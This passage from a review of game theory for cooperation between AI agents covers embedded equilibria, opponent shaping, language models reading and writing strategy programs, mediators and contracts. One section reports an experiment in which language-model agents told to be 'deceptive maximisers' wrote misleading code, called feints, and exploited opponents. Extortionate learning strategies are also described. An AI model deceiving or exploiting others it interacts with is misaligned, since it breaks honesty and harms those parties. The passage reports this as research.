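The agent can then learn from experience whether its partner is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Punishment in later rounds therefore doesn't affect an agent's choice, and past rounds matter only as evidence about its partner. Each agent starts by assigning some probability to its partner being an exact copy. If the partner isn't a copy, the agent assumes that the partner's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

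Both agents have the same beliefs and the same rule for breaking ties, so they always make the same move, although neither knows this in advance. Matching moves are more likely if they are copies than if they are strangers, so each match raises the probability c that an agent assigns to its partner being a copy. The partner's probability of cooperating is c higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects, so the agent cooperates once c exceeds one half.

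Suppose c starts at 10 percent and 5 percent of the strategies in the pool never cooperate with a defector. Suppose also that in each round, half of the other strategies that are still defecting switch to cooperation.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of strategies that would still have defected | Probability that the partner is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17.5% |
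| 2 | 28.8% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% |

Both agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If c had started at 4 percent, it would never have risen above about 45 percent, because the evidence would also fit a stranger that always defects, and both agents would have defected forever. In general, if m is the share of the pool that never stops defecting, cooperation begins only if c starts above m/(1 + m), which is about 4.8 percent here.

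A stranger could exploit this reasoning by matching the agent's moves for four rounds and defecting in the fifth. It would get a payoff of 3 only once, because the mismatch would prove that the stranger was not a copy, and the agent would defect from then on.

### Embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching strategies assumes the others will keep theirs. That assumption can be wrong when the players run similar programs, because whatever leads one to switch might lead the others to switch too. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define an *embedded equilibrium*, a stable pattern of play among agents that treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

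The definition needs a rule for moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. If both players always cooperate, they cannot learn from observation what one would do if the other defected. Meulemans and colleagues supply a *dependency distribution*, a set of probabilities, known to all the players, for the different ways their behaviour might be related. It could reflect, for instance, a shared origin or a developer's decision to train an agent against itself. The players use the true probabilities for moves they make in equilibrium and the dependency distribution for all other moves.

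Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that two players make the same move, whichever move that is. If both cooperate, a player who considers defecting expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 it gets from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is not, because a player who considers cooperating expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is more than the 1 it gets from defecting. Mutual cooperation is stable as long as a player who considers defecting expects its partner to defect with probability at least 1/2. This threshold is lower than the earlier 3/4 because a player in equilibrium is already certain what its partner will do if the player makes its own usual move.

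A correlated equilibrium, in which a common device sends each player a private message about what to do, cannot support cooperation in this way. The messages may coordinate the players, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes the other will obey, so defection remains better.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already proposed a concept that allows cooperation, the *dependency equilibrium*. It is a probability distribution over combinations of moves in which every move that a player makes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for that player, given what the move implies about the other players' moves. Spohn evaluates moves with zero probability by using a sequence of distributions that converges to the equilibrium. Any sequence that supports the equilibrium is allowed, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria of the prisoner's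 dilemma.

An embedded equilibrium is more demanding because the dependency distribution comes from outside, so players cannot justify cooperation by assuming whatever correlation supports it. But someone has to know the right distribution. For example, if a defector's partner would still cooperate with probability 0.6, defecting would be worth 2.2, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

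### What the convergence theorem establishes

Learning agents need not agree on a dependency distribution. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs about how its behaviour relates to everyone else's, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium under four assumptions:

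- The game repeats forever, and every agent sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, which here means that they give some probability to the real universe, including the agent itself.
- Each agent gives every possible history some probability, so that it can work out what any move would imply.
- Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, using evidential reasoning.

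For any margin of error and any probability below 1, there is then a time after which, with at least that probability, each agent's predictions are within the margin and the agents are playing best responses to them. This happens because the initial probability an agent gives to the real universe limits its total expected prediction error. If that probability is 1/1,024, the agent's expected errors add up to at most 10 bits over the whole game, so they must eventually become negligible.

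The grain of truth condition is harder to meet here than in the original theorem, because the real universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents, and also by introducing the *reflective universal inductor*, an idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. If the agents' initial beliefs about themselves are independent of their initial beliefs about others, the theorem reduces to that of Kalai and Lehrer, and the agents approach a Nash equilibrium.

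The theorem guarantees that agents' beliefs match what happens, but those beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the agents acted differently. Two agents that always cooperate never find out whether one would have defected if the other had. The causal theorist would say that they are wrong about this, and further cooperation would not show otherwise. The problem is worse when agents do not know their payoffs in advance. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never try one and never correct the belief.

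### Experiments with foundation models

Real systems cannot plan over an infinite future, so Meulemans and colleagues also analyse agents that plan only one or a few steps ahead and predict their own behaviour after that. Planning improves the agent's choices, the agent learns to predict those improved choices, and its next round of planning uses the updated predictions. Under further assumptions, the agent's choices approach those of an agent that plans without limit.

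In August 2026 the group reported in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) that foundation models behave as the theory predicts. Agents built on these models consistently converged to stable cooperation in simplified social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The researchers attribute this to similarity inference, in which an agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does. When the agent's planning leads it to consider cooperating, it predicts that a similar partner will cooperate too.

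The result contrasts with the newer language models that nearly always defected in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Planning may account for part of the difference. An agent that plans uses a model to predict what would follow each of its possible moves, and these conditional predictions include whatever the move indicates about its partner. But agents that meet repeatedly and care about later rounds can also cooperate because they expect punishment for defecting, so cooperation alone does not prove that conditional prediction is the cause. The two explanations make different predictions when agents ignore future payoffs, as in the worked example, or when the experimenter varies how similar the partner is without changing its power to punish.

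*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* also supports the idea that models respond to similarity of behaviour. It analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Models that seemed to favour copies of themselves were responding to how closely they expected their partner's choices to correlate with their own. They cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. An evidential reasoner would behave this way, whereas a model with loyalty to itself would have favoured the copy.

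The same study found that an outsider can predict a model's behaviour without its code. A simple method based on observing a model in 5 to 10 scenarios explained about half the variation in its later decisions on average, and up to 70 percent in the most predictable cases. But the models did not share a single idea of what rationality requires, as some model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Two agents from different developers therefore cannot rely on Hofstadter's third step, even if both are trying to be rational and each knows that the other is too.

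## Whether learning agents and language models reach these equilibria

A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium does not show how agents would reach it. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, successful programs spread through a population, but all eight programs were available from the start, so nobody had to discover them. Agents that learn their own policies usually begin with partners that do not reward cooperation.

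Cooperation between agents does not show that they have reached an equilibrium. Most experiments compare only a few policies or learning methods, so they cannot rule out that an agent could do better with one that nobody tried.

### Why independent learners defect

Many learning agents improve by *gradient ascent*. A set of numbers, called parameters, determines the agent's policy. The agent estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect its average payoff, then shifts each parameter in the direction that raises the payoff. A *naive learner* does this while treating the other agent's current policy as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that two naive learners with random starting policies usually learn to defect, even in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

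A simplified example shows why. Suppose Row finds out Column's move before choosing its own, as it could by simulating Column. Row cooperates with probability r if Column cooperates, and always defects if Column defects. Column cooperates with probability y. Their average payoffs are:

- Row: 1 + (2 − r)y;
- Column: 1 + (2r − 1)y.

Column gains by cooperating only if r is above one half. But as long as Column sometimes cooperates, raising r lowers Row's payoff if y stays the same, because Row gives up 1 each time it rewards Column. A naive Row therefore lowers r. Once r is below one half, a naive Column lowers y, and both end up with 1. If Row had kept r at 1, Column would have learned to cooperate and both would have got 2, but a naive Row doesn't take this into account because it treats y as fixed.

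### Opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule, LOLA, that accounts for the other agent's learning. Row maximises its payoff against the policy Column will have after one more naive learning step, rather than against Column's current policy. Row's own parameters affect the size and direction of that step, so Row can choose them partly for their effect on what Column learns. This is called *opponent shaping*.

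Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' average payoffs, and let η be the learning rate that Row assumes for Column. In the example, LOLA changes r in proportion to

∂V₁/∂r + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂r∂y.

A naive learner would use only the term ∂V₁/∂r, which is −y. The rest is η times the product of two quantities: how much Row gains when Column cooperates more (2 − r) and how much a higher r increases Column's incentive to cooperate (2). The total is −y + 2η(2 − r). If η is one half, this equals 2 − r − y, which is positive until both probabilities reach 1. Row therefore raises r, and once r passes one half, Column learns to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that LOLA treats the opponent's learning step as a function of the agent's own parameters, which is why researchers describe this as differentiating through that step.

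Shaping cannot help in the ordinary single-round dilemma. Column earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Row does, so Row cannot change the direction in which Column learns. One agent's policy can affect what the other gains by cooperating only if the game is repeated or the agents have some insight into each other.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated game, with the payoffs of the running example reduced by 3. Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up earning about −2 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit for tat and cooperated. LOLA also worked when agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed behaviour.

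A player facing a naive learner gained by switching to LOLA, but a player facing LOLA gained nothing more by switching to a version that looked one step further ahead. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA learners are in equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules. They did not search for the best reply among all possible strategies.

LOLA assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. In a test game, two players choose numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, for a total payoff of 0. Two LOLA learners with η = 0.1 each raise their own number, expecting the other to lower theirs. They settle where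 x + y is about 1.31, for a total payoff of about −0.82.

Later methods tried to correct this. According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) blends LOLA with a more stable method, while COLA removes the inconsistent assumption about the opponent. However, a self-interested developer would not always choose the more stable rule. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) found that two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners in the test game, but that LOLA exploited SOS, which made the choice between them a prisoner's dilemma.

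*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended opponent shaping to language models with a method that uses structured prompts and needs no explicit model of the opponent's learning rule. It found that language model agents can influence what other players learn just by playing against them.

### Learning when each agent can predict the other

Hutter's main experiments gave learning agents the kind of access to their opponents that εGroundedFairBot has. Each agent learned four probabilities: how often to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, and how often to cooperate when it made no prediction, when it predicted cooperation, and when it predicted defection. At least 0.1 percent of the time, each agent had to move without predicting, so that the chain of predictions would end. The agents played single rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 30 and mutual defection gave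 each 10. If only one defected, it received 40 and the other received 0.

εGroundedFairBot was among the policies they could learn, but naive learners ended in mutual defection. Two LOLA learners did much better, depending on how η compared with the opponent's actual learning rate. When η was far too low, they behaved like naive learners and defected. When it was about three times the actual rate, they almost always cooperated after 1,000 learning steps. At still higher values, cooperation became less reliable but remained the most likely outcome.

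Naive learners could not even maintain cooperation. When Hutter started some of them close to εGroundedFairBot, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against a partner that is almost εGroundedFairBot but sometimes acts at random, an agent does slightly better by always cooperating than by copying, because copying a stray defection provokes retaliation. A naive learner therefore looks at its partner less often, which weakens the partner's reason to cooperate. A population of FairBots can drift towards CooperateBot in a similar way. LOLA learners resisted this drift because their learning rule accounts for the fact that a partner would learn to defect against unconditional cooperation.

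These agents reached stable cooperation but not an exact equilibrium. With η equal to the actual learning rate, LOLA pairs averaged about 29 out of a possible 30, but their payoffs kept fluctuating, and Hutter concluded that they were still trying to exploit each other. Their final policies also differed. One agent often defected when it moved without looking, while the other cooperated fairly often after predicting defection.

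Shaping had worse effects in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Hutter kept the payoffs except that both lost 30 if they both went straight. With naive learners, one always went straight and the other always swerved, for an average of 20. With LOLA, each agent could try to force the other to swerve. When an agent with η = 3 played one with η = 1, the first averaged 33 and the second averaged 9.8. Two agents using a simplified version of the rule with a high η could both end up going straight.

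### A threshold for selfish learning

Naive learners can move towards cooperation if their policies already respond strongly enough to each other. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculated how strong the response must be. Each player chooses a number, θ₁ or θ₂, between −5 and 5. The players then cooperate with probabilities

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁),

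where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither responds at all.

In the running example, Row's average payoff is 1 − p₁ + 2p₂. Raising θ₁ slightly makes both players more likely to cooperate, and changes Row's payoff at the rate

−p₁(1 − p₁) + 2γp₂(1 − p₂).

If both numbers start at 0, both probabilities are one half and the rate is (2γ − 1)/4. By symmetry, both players learn to cooperate more if γ is above one half and less if it is below. Raising θ₁ lowers Row's payoff by 1 for each unit of extra cooperation by Row and raises it by 2 for each unit by Column, so Row gains only if Column's cooperation rises more than half as much as Row's.

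For any symmetric two-move game, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. Provided that R + T is greater than P + S, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

The payoffs in the running example give a threshold of (3 + 1 − 2 − 0)/(2 + 3 − 1 − 0) = 1/2. Todorov and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in their main dilemma, which give a threshold of 3/7. They tested 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 random starts per value, and the learners switched to cooperation close to the predicted thresholds.

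Players that learn to cooperate have not necessarily reached an equilibrium, because gradient ascent follows the effects of small changes only. The table shows what happens in the running example when both players have reached 5, where they almost always cooperate, and Row then switches to −5.

| Coupling γ | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18% | 82% | 2.45 |
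| 1.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.23 |

At γ = 0.7, Column keeps cooperating because its own number is high, so Row gains by switching. The cooperative outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, even though γ is above the learning threshold. At γ = 1.5, Row loses by switching. Todorov and colleagues checked Row's whole range of numbers with their own payoffs and also found that cooperation was an equilibrium at 1.5 but not at 0.7.

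That is a true equilibrium of a restricted game, in which players can choose their numbers but not the formula that forces them to respond to each other. If Row could keep its number at 5 and submit a program that always defected, it would get 3.

In another experiment, the players had to learn the strength of the response as well as their own numbers. They cooperated if that strength started at 1.5, but did not reliably learn to cooperate if it started at zero. The networks that Oesterheld and colleagues trained with a similarity signal also did not reliably learn to cooperate unless they were pretrained.

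### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way for ordinary learners to cooperate without calculating each other's learning steps. They used sequence models, which are networks that choose each move based on the full history of the game. Such a model can adapt to a new partner within a single game without changing its parameters, which training adjusts more slowly over many games.

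The agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent. The simple opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and all five were chosen at random. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to infer this from its moves.

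Learners trained in this mixed pool came to cooperate with each other, under both a standard learning method and a new one based on predicting the course of the game. Removing the simple opponents led to mutual defection instead. So did telling each learner at the start whether it faced another learner and, if not, the simple opponent's exact probabilities. This information prevented cooperation because learners that knew whom they faced did not have to learn to adapt during play.

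Weis and colleagues traced the path to cooperation through *extortion*. An extortionate player rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, and keeps most of the benefit. In the earlier example, Row could set r at 0.6. Column would then get 1.2 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so it would learn to cooperate, while Row would get 2.4. To test whether this happened, the researchers trained the agents in stages:

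1. They trained an agent against simple opponents only. It learned to identify each opponent and find a good response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, first within games and then, as training changed their parameters, from one game to the next.

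In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The simple opponents keep the learners adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by one another.

The agents saw only each other's moves, so this is not a program equilibrium. Steady cooperation also cannot be an exact Nash equilibrium, because the game has a fixed last round. Weis and colleagues approximated an endless game with 100 rounds, which they considered long enough for their small networks.

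### Can language models read strategy code?

Language models can read a program and reason about it in ordinary words, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well they do this on 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to find the correct answers.

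A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the tests also included versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and versions in which every name was a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
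| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Scrambling the names in the code reduced accuracy only slightly for the best models, so they were mostly following the code's logic. Some models were much more accurate when they reasoned before answering. Without that step, Mistral Small predicted only 40.2 percent of the original programs correctly. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

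This accuracy could be enough for cooperation. Suppose Column predicts the move of Row's program correctly with probability a, whichever move it makes, and copies the predicted move. Row then gets 2a on average for cooperating and 3 − 2a for defecting, so cooperating is better if a is above 75 percent. At 88 percent, Row gets 1.76 for cooperating and 1.24 for defecting. But the test used programs that weren't written to fool a language model, and each prediction was about one very simple opponent.

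### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. Two agents, both running on Kimi K2, each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game. Each program received the opponent's code as an input. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs for the next match, for ten matches in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three objectives:

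- *payoff maximisers* tried only to get the highest score;
- *cooperative maximisers* tried to score highly without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
- *deceptive maximisers* could mislead the opponent, including through the way they presented their code.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

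All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative maximiser. The other two types exploited cooperative maximisers to some extent, but deception brought little advantage. As judged by GPT-4o, cooperative maximisers often added defences against the opponent's last program and rarely tried to exploit it. Deceptive maximisers tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type that regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead.

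The agents kept reacting to each other's programs, but the programs they wrote examined the opponent's code much less after the first match and relied more on the moves already played. The programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, but more complex for most of the experiment in the Coin Game. One deceptive maximiser wrote a program that simulated the opponent's likely reply to each of its own possible moves before choosing.

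A simulation based on the average payoffs tested which objectives would last in a population where more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive maximisers, depending on its starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The outcomes are stable among three objectives given to one model, which is a much weaker test than comparing each program with every possible alternative. Two tit-for-tat programs, for example, are not an equilibrium over ten rounds. With the payoffs used here, each scores 30, but a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32 against tit-for-tat. Repeated play can also explain much of the cooperation, since most of the later programs relied on past moves.

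Language models can also cooperate where cooperation is not an equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when their prompts described a multi-round game in which both sides could gain. These agents did not read each other's code, and the results depended on the prompt and the model.

### Improving a program against a known opponent

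*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns the exchange of code into a training method. OpenAI's o4-mini reads one agent's program and writes a reply to it. The method checks the reply for errors and plays it against the other program, and the model uses the error messages, moves and scores to revise it. The agents take turns, each improving its program while the other's stays fixed.

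The method quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games. In one, both players get 11 if they choose the best pair of moves, but each loses 30 if only one of them switches to its move from the second-best pair. In a harder task, two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. The method therefore returned the best pair of programs it had found during the search.

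In all these games, the agents succeeded or failed together, so the results are weak evidence about agents with different goals. The language model read the programs' code while writing them, but the finished programs did not read each other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a program that does not read its opponent's code is to defect, so improving programs in this way would lead to mutual defection.

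### Tournaments between strategies that people can read

People tried writing programs for such games before language models could. In a 2013 tournament, each program received its opponent's source code, but analysing it was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A 2014 tournament instead gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes both tournaments as steps towards a contest in which a language model interprets strategies written in ordinary English rather than code.

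In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, chooses whether to share 60 units equally with a recipient or take them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model reads both texts and determines which choice the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair plays twice, once with each player as dictator.

Glass measures payoffs on a scale where each extra unit matters less than the one before. On this scale, sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. The two rounds together therefore form a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player gains about five times what the cooperator loses, compared with twice in the running example.

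Nine strategies each played every strategy, including themselves:

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | recipients that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperative recipients, except those that are too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | recipients that would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | recipients that follow norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
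| Anti-exploiter | recipients that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | recipients whose copies would cooperate with one another | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | recipients whose decisions depend on whom they face | 52.86 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | no one | 40.43 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81, respectively. These models are much newer than those that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested, but they had a different task, which was to interpret strategies they were given rather than choose or write their own. The tournament therefore shows how consistently the models read strategies, not whether they would cooperate themselves.

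Mirror is similar to FairBot but written in plain language. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but when two Mirrors meet, their rule allows either sharing or taking. Here, the language model chose sharing, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the strategies.

Conditional cooperators can also punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports selfish players, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. Glass simulated how authors' choices of strategy might change if authors strongly favoured successful ones. From about 80 percent of random starting mixes, Cooperation coalition became common and Generous nearly disappeared. From the rest, Chivalry became common and Generous survived, with nearly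 complete cooperation in both cases.

If everyone chooses Mirror, nobody can gain by switching to any of the other eight strategies. As with FairBot, this would hold for every possible strategy if the language model always read Mirror's opponents correctly. Everyone choosing Selfish is also an equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in a program game.

Glass argues that authors would still avoid Selfish if they thought they might face any of the nine strategies. Cooperation coalition does at least as well as Selfish against all nine and better against some. But that comparison holds only for these nine, since no strategy does best against every possible opponent.

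## Mediators, contracts and other outside commitment devices

Agents that cannot read, test or predict each other can still cooperate if an outsider makes their promises binding. Each agent then only needs to know the rules of the arrangement and trust whoever carries them out.

### Delegating to a mediator

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that publishes a rule for how it will move on behalf of any players who delegate to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed the idea and developed it in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator cannot force players to delegate, and those who decline choose their own moves.

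Suppose a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and it earns 1 more if Column also delegates. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because Row gets 1 against a defecting Column whether it delegates or defects. But a player has a reason to delegate rather than defect unless it is sure that the other will not delegate.

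A mediator checks whether both players have delegated to it, much as CliqueBot checks whether both programs have the same text, and it has a similar weakness. If two mediators offer the same rule and the players choose different ones, each mediator has only one player and defects on that player's behalf.

A mediator can also randomise. In the game where two players each fight or relinquish, it could toss a coin to decide who fights, and fight on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. In general, a mediator may accept many messages and needs a plan for every group of players that might delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a choice between delegating and not delegating is enough to produce any equilibrium in which everyone delegates. They also proved that in symmetric games one such equilibrium always maximises the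 players' total payoff.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) considers mediators that also see the moves of players who do not delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mediator could cooperate with a player who cooperates directly. This would be better for that player, but the opponent would then earn 2 by delegating and 3 by defecting, so delegating would no longer do at least as well as defecting against every opponent.

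*AI Mediators* (2025) argues for applying mediation earlier, to the design of the agents. How well an agent's prompt, tools or fine-tuning work often depends on what the designers of competing agents chose.

### Protection against coalitions

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one player acting alone. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would gain if they both switched to cooperation.

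A *strong mediated equilibrium* is a strong equilibrium of the game with a mediator. Mutual delegation is one in the example above. If only one player stops delegating, that player gets at most 1, and the two together cannot both get more than 2 because their payoffs never add up to more than 4.

With three players, the mediator's rule has to deter pairs from leaving as well as individuals. Suppose each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and each contribution gives 0.4 to each of the three players. Everyone gets 1.2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A mediator contributes for everyone if all three delegate, but contributes nothing if one player leaves, so that player gets at most 1. If the mediator still contributes for a lone delegator, the other two can leave together, keep their units and get 1.4 each. If it contributes nothing in that case too, they get only 1 each, and no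 group can make all its members better off by leaving.

A mediator can't prevent groups from deviating in every game, because it controls only the players who stay. If any two of three players can vote to split a prize of 3 between themselves, they can abandon an equal split and take 1.5 each, whatever the mediator does with the third vote. Checking every group also takes much more computation as agents are added, since three agents can form 7 groups and 20 can form more than a million. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes learning agents' trouble finding strong mediated equilibria to this growth.

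In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied how much information a mediator needs. They found a natural class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by coalitions.

### Contracts and side payments

A contract lets players choose their own moves but attaches payments to those moves. Suppose Row and Column agree that a player who defects must pay the other t. If both defect, the payments cancel.

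| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Row defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row does better by cooperating when 2 > 3 − t. If Column defects, Row does better by cooperating when t > 1. Both conditions simplify to t > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation strictly dominant, while a payment of exactly 1 leaves Row indifferent. When t exceeds 1, both players cooperate and nobody has to pay.

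An enforcer outside the game, such as a court or a marketplace that holds a deposit from each agent, must observe the moves and collect the payment. If the enforcer detects a defection with probability d, the payment must exceed 1/d. For example, if it misses half of all defections, the payment must be above 2.

An outsider could instead offer rewards. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, in which the outsider promises payments that it never has to make. In the stag hunt, it could promise to compensate anyone who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag is then the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt it and nobody claims the money. The method works when the desired outcome is already an equilibrium in which players choose their moves without randomizing. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium,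 so the outsider would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 every time. The two payments would total at least 2, which is all that the players together gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Contracts can also produce payoffs that no mediator could. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can either take a guaranteed payoff of 1, leaving player 2 with nothing, or take nothing and let player 2 get 10. No combination of moves gives player 1 more than 1. If player 2 agrees to pay player 1 5 for the helpful move, each gets 5. But this requires payoffs that players can transfer to each other, and money, for example, may not compensate someone for an object of sentimental value.

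A promise by one side is not enough to secure mutual cooperation. If only Row promises to pay 1.1 for Column's cooperation, Column cooperates, but Row still does better by defecting. Row then gets 1.9 and Column gets 1.1. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 3, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation. As Tewolde and colleagues note, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that letting each player commit unilaterally to side payments does not in general solve the dilemma. In later work, players build up their payments in steps, or everyone must accept a contract before it takes effect.

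### What smart contracts can bind

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital assets and release them by fixed rules without a court. If the two items in the running example were digital tokens, each agent could deposit its token with such a program. The program would swap the tokens if both arrived and return the token if only one did. It would be a mediator, because swapping the tokens amounts to cooperating on behalf of both agents, and returning a single token amounts to defecting on behalf of its owner.

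Most moves happen outside the ledger, where a smart contract cannot carry them out or verify them itself. For example, it cannot post a parcel or detect whether one has arrived. It can hold a deposit of more than 1 from each agent, but it needs a source of information about who defected, and the agents have to trust that source. If an agent can bribe the source for less than 1, the agent again gains by defecting.

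A smart contract also cannot stop an agent from signing a different contract elsewhere. If the penalty for defecting is 1.5, cooperation is only 0.5 better than defection, so a third party who wants the deal to fail can offer Row slightly more than 0.5 to defect. The contract runs as written even if the code contains a mistake or something happens that its programmers did not foresee.

The power to commit irrevocably can also help one side take most of the gains from cooperation. Suppose Row moves first and locks up a large deposit that it loses if it cooperates without Column also cooperating and paying it 0.9. Column gets 1.1 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and Row gets 2.9. If Column has already made the same commitment, neither can accept the other's terms without losing its deposit, so both have a reason to commit first.

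### CoopEval: testing these devices on language models

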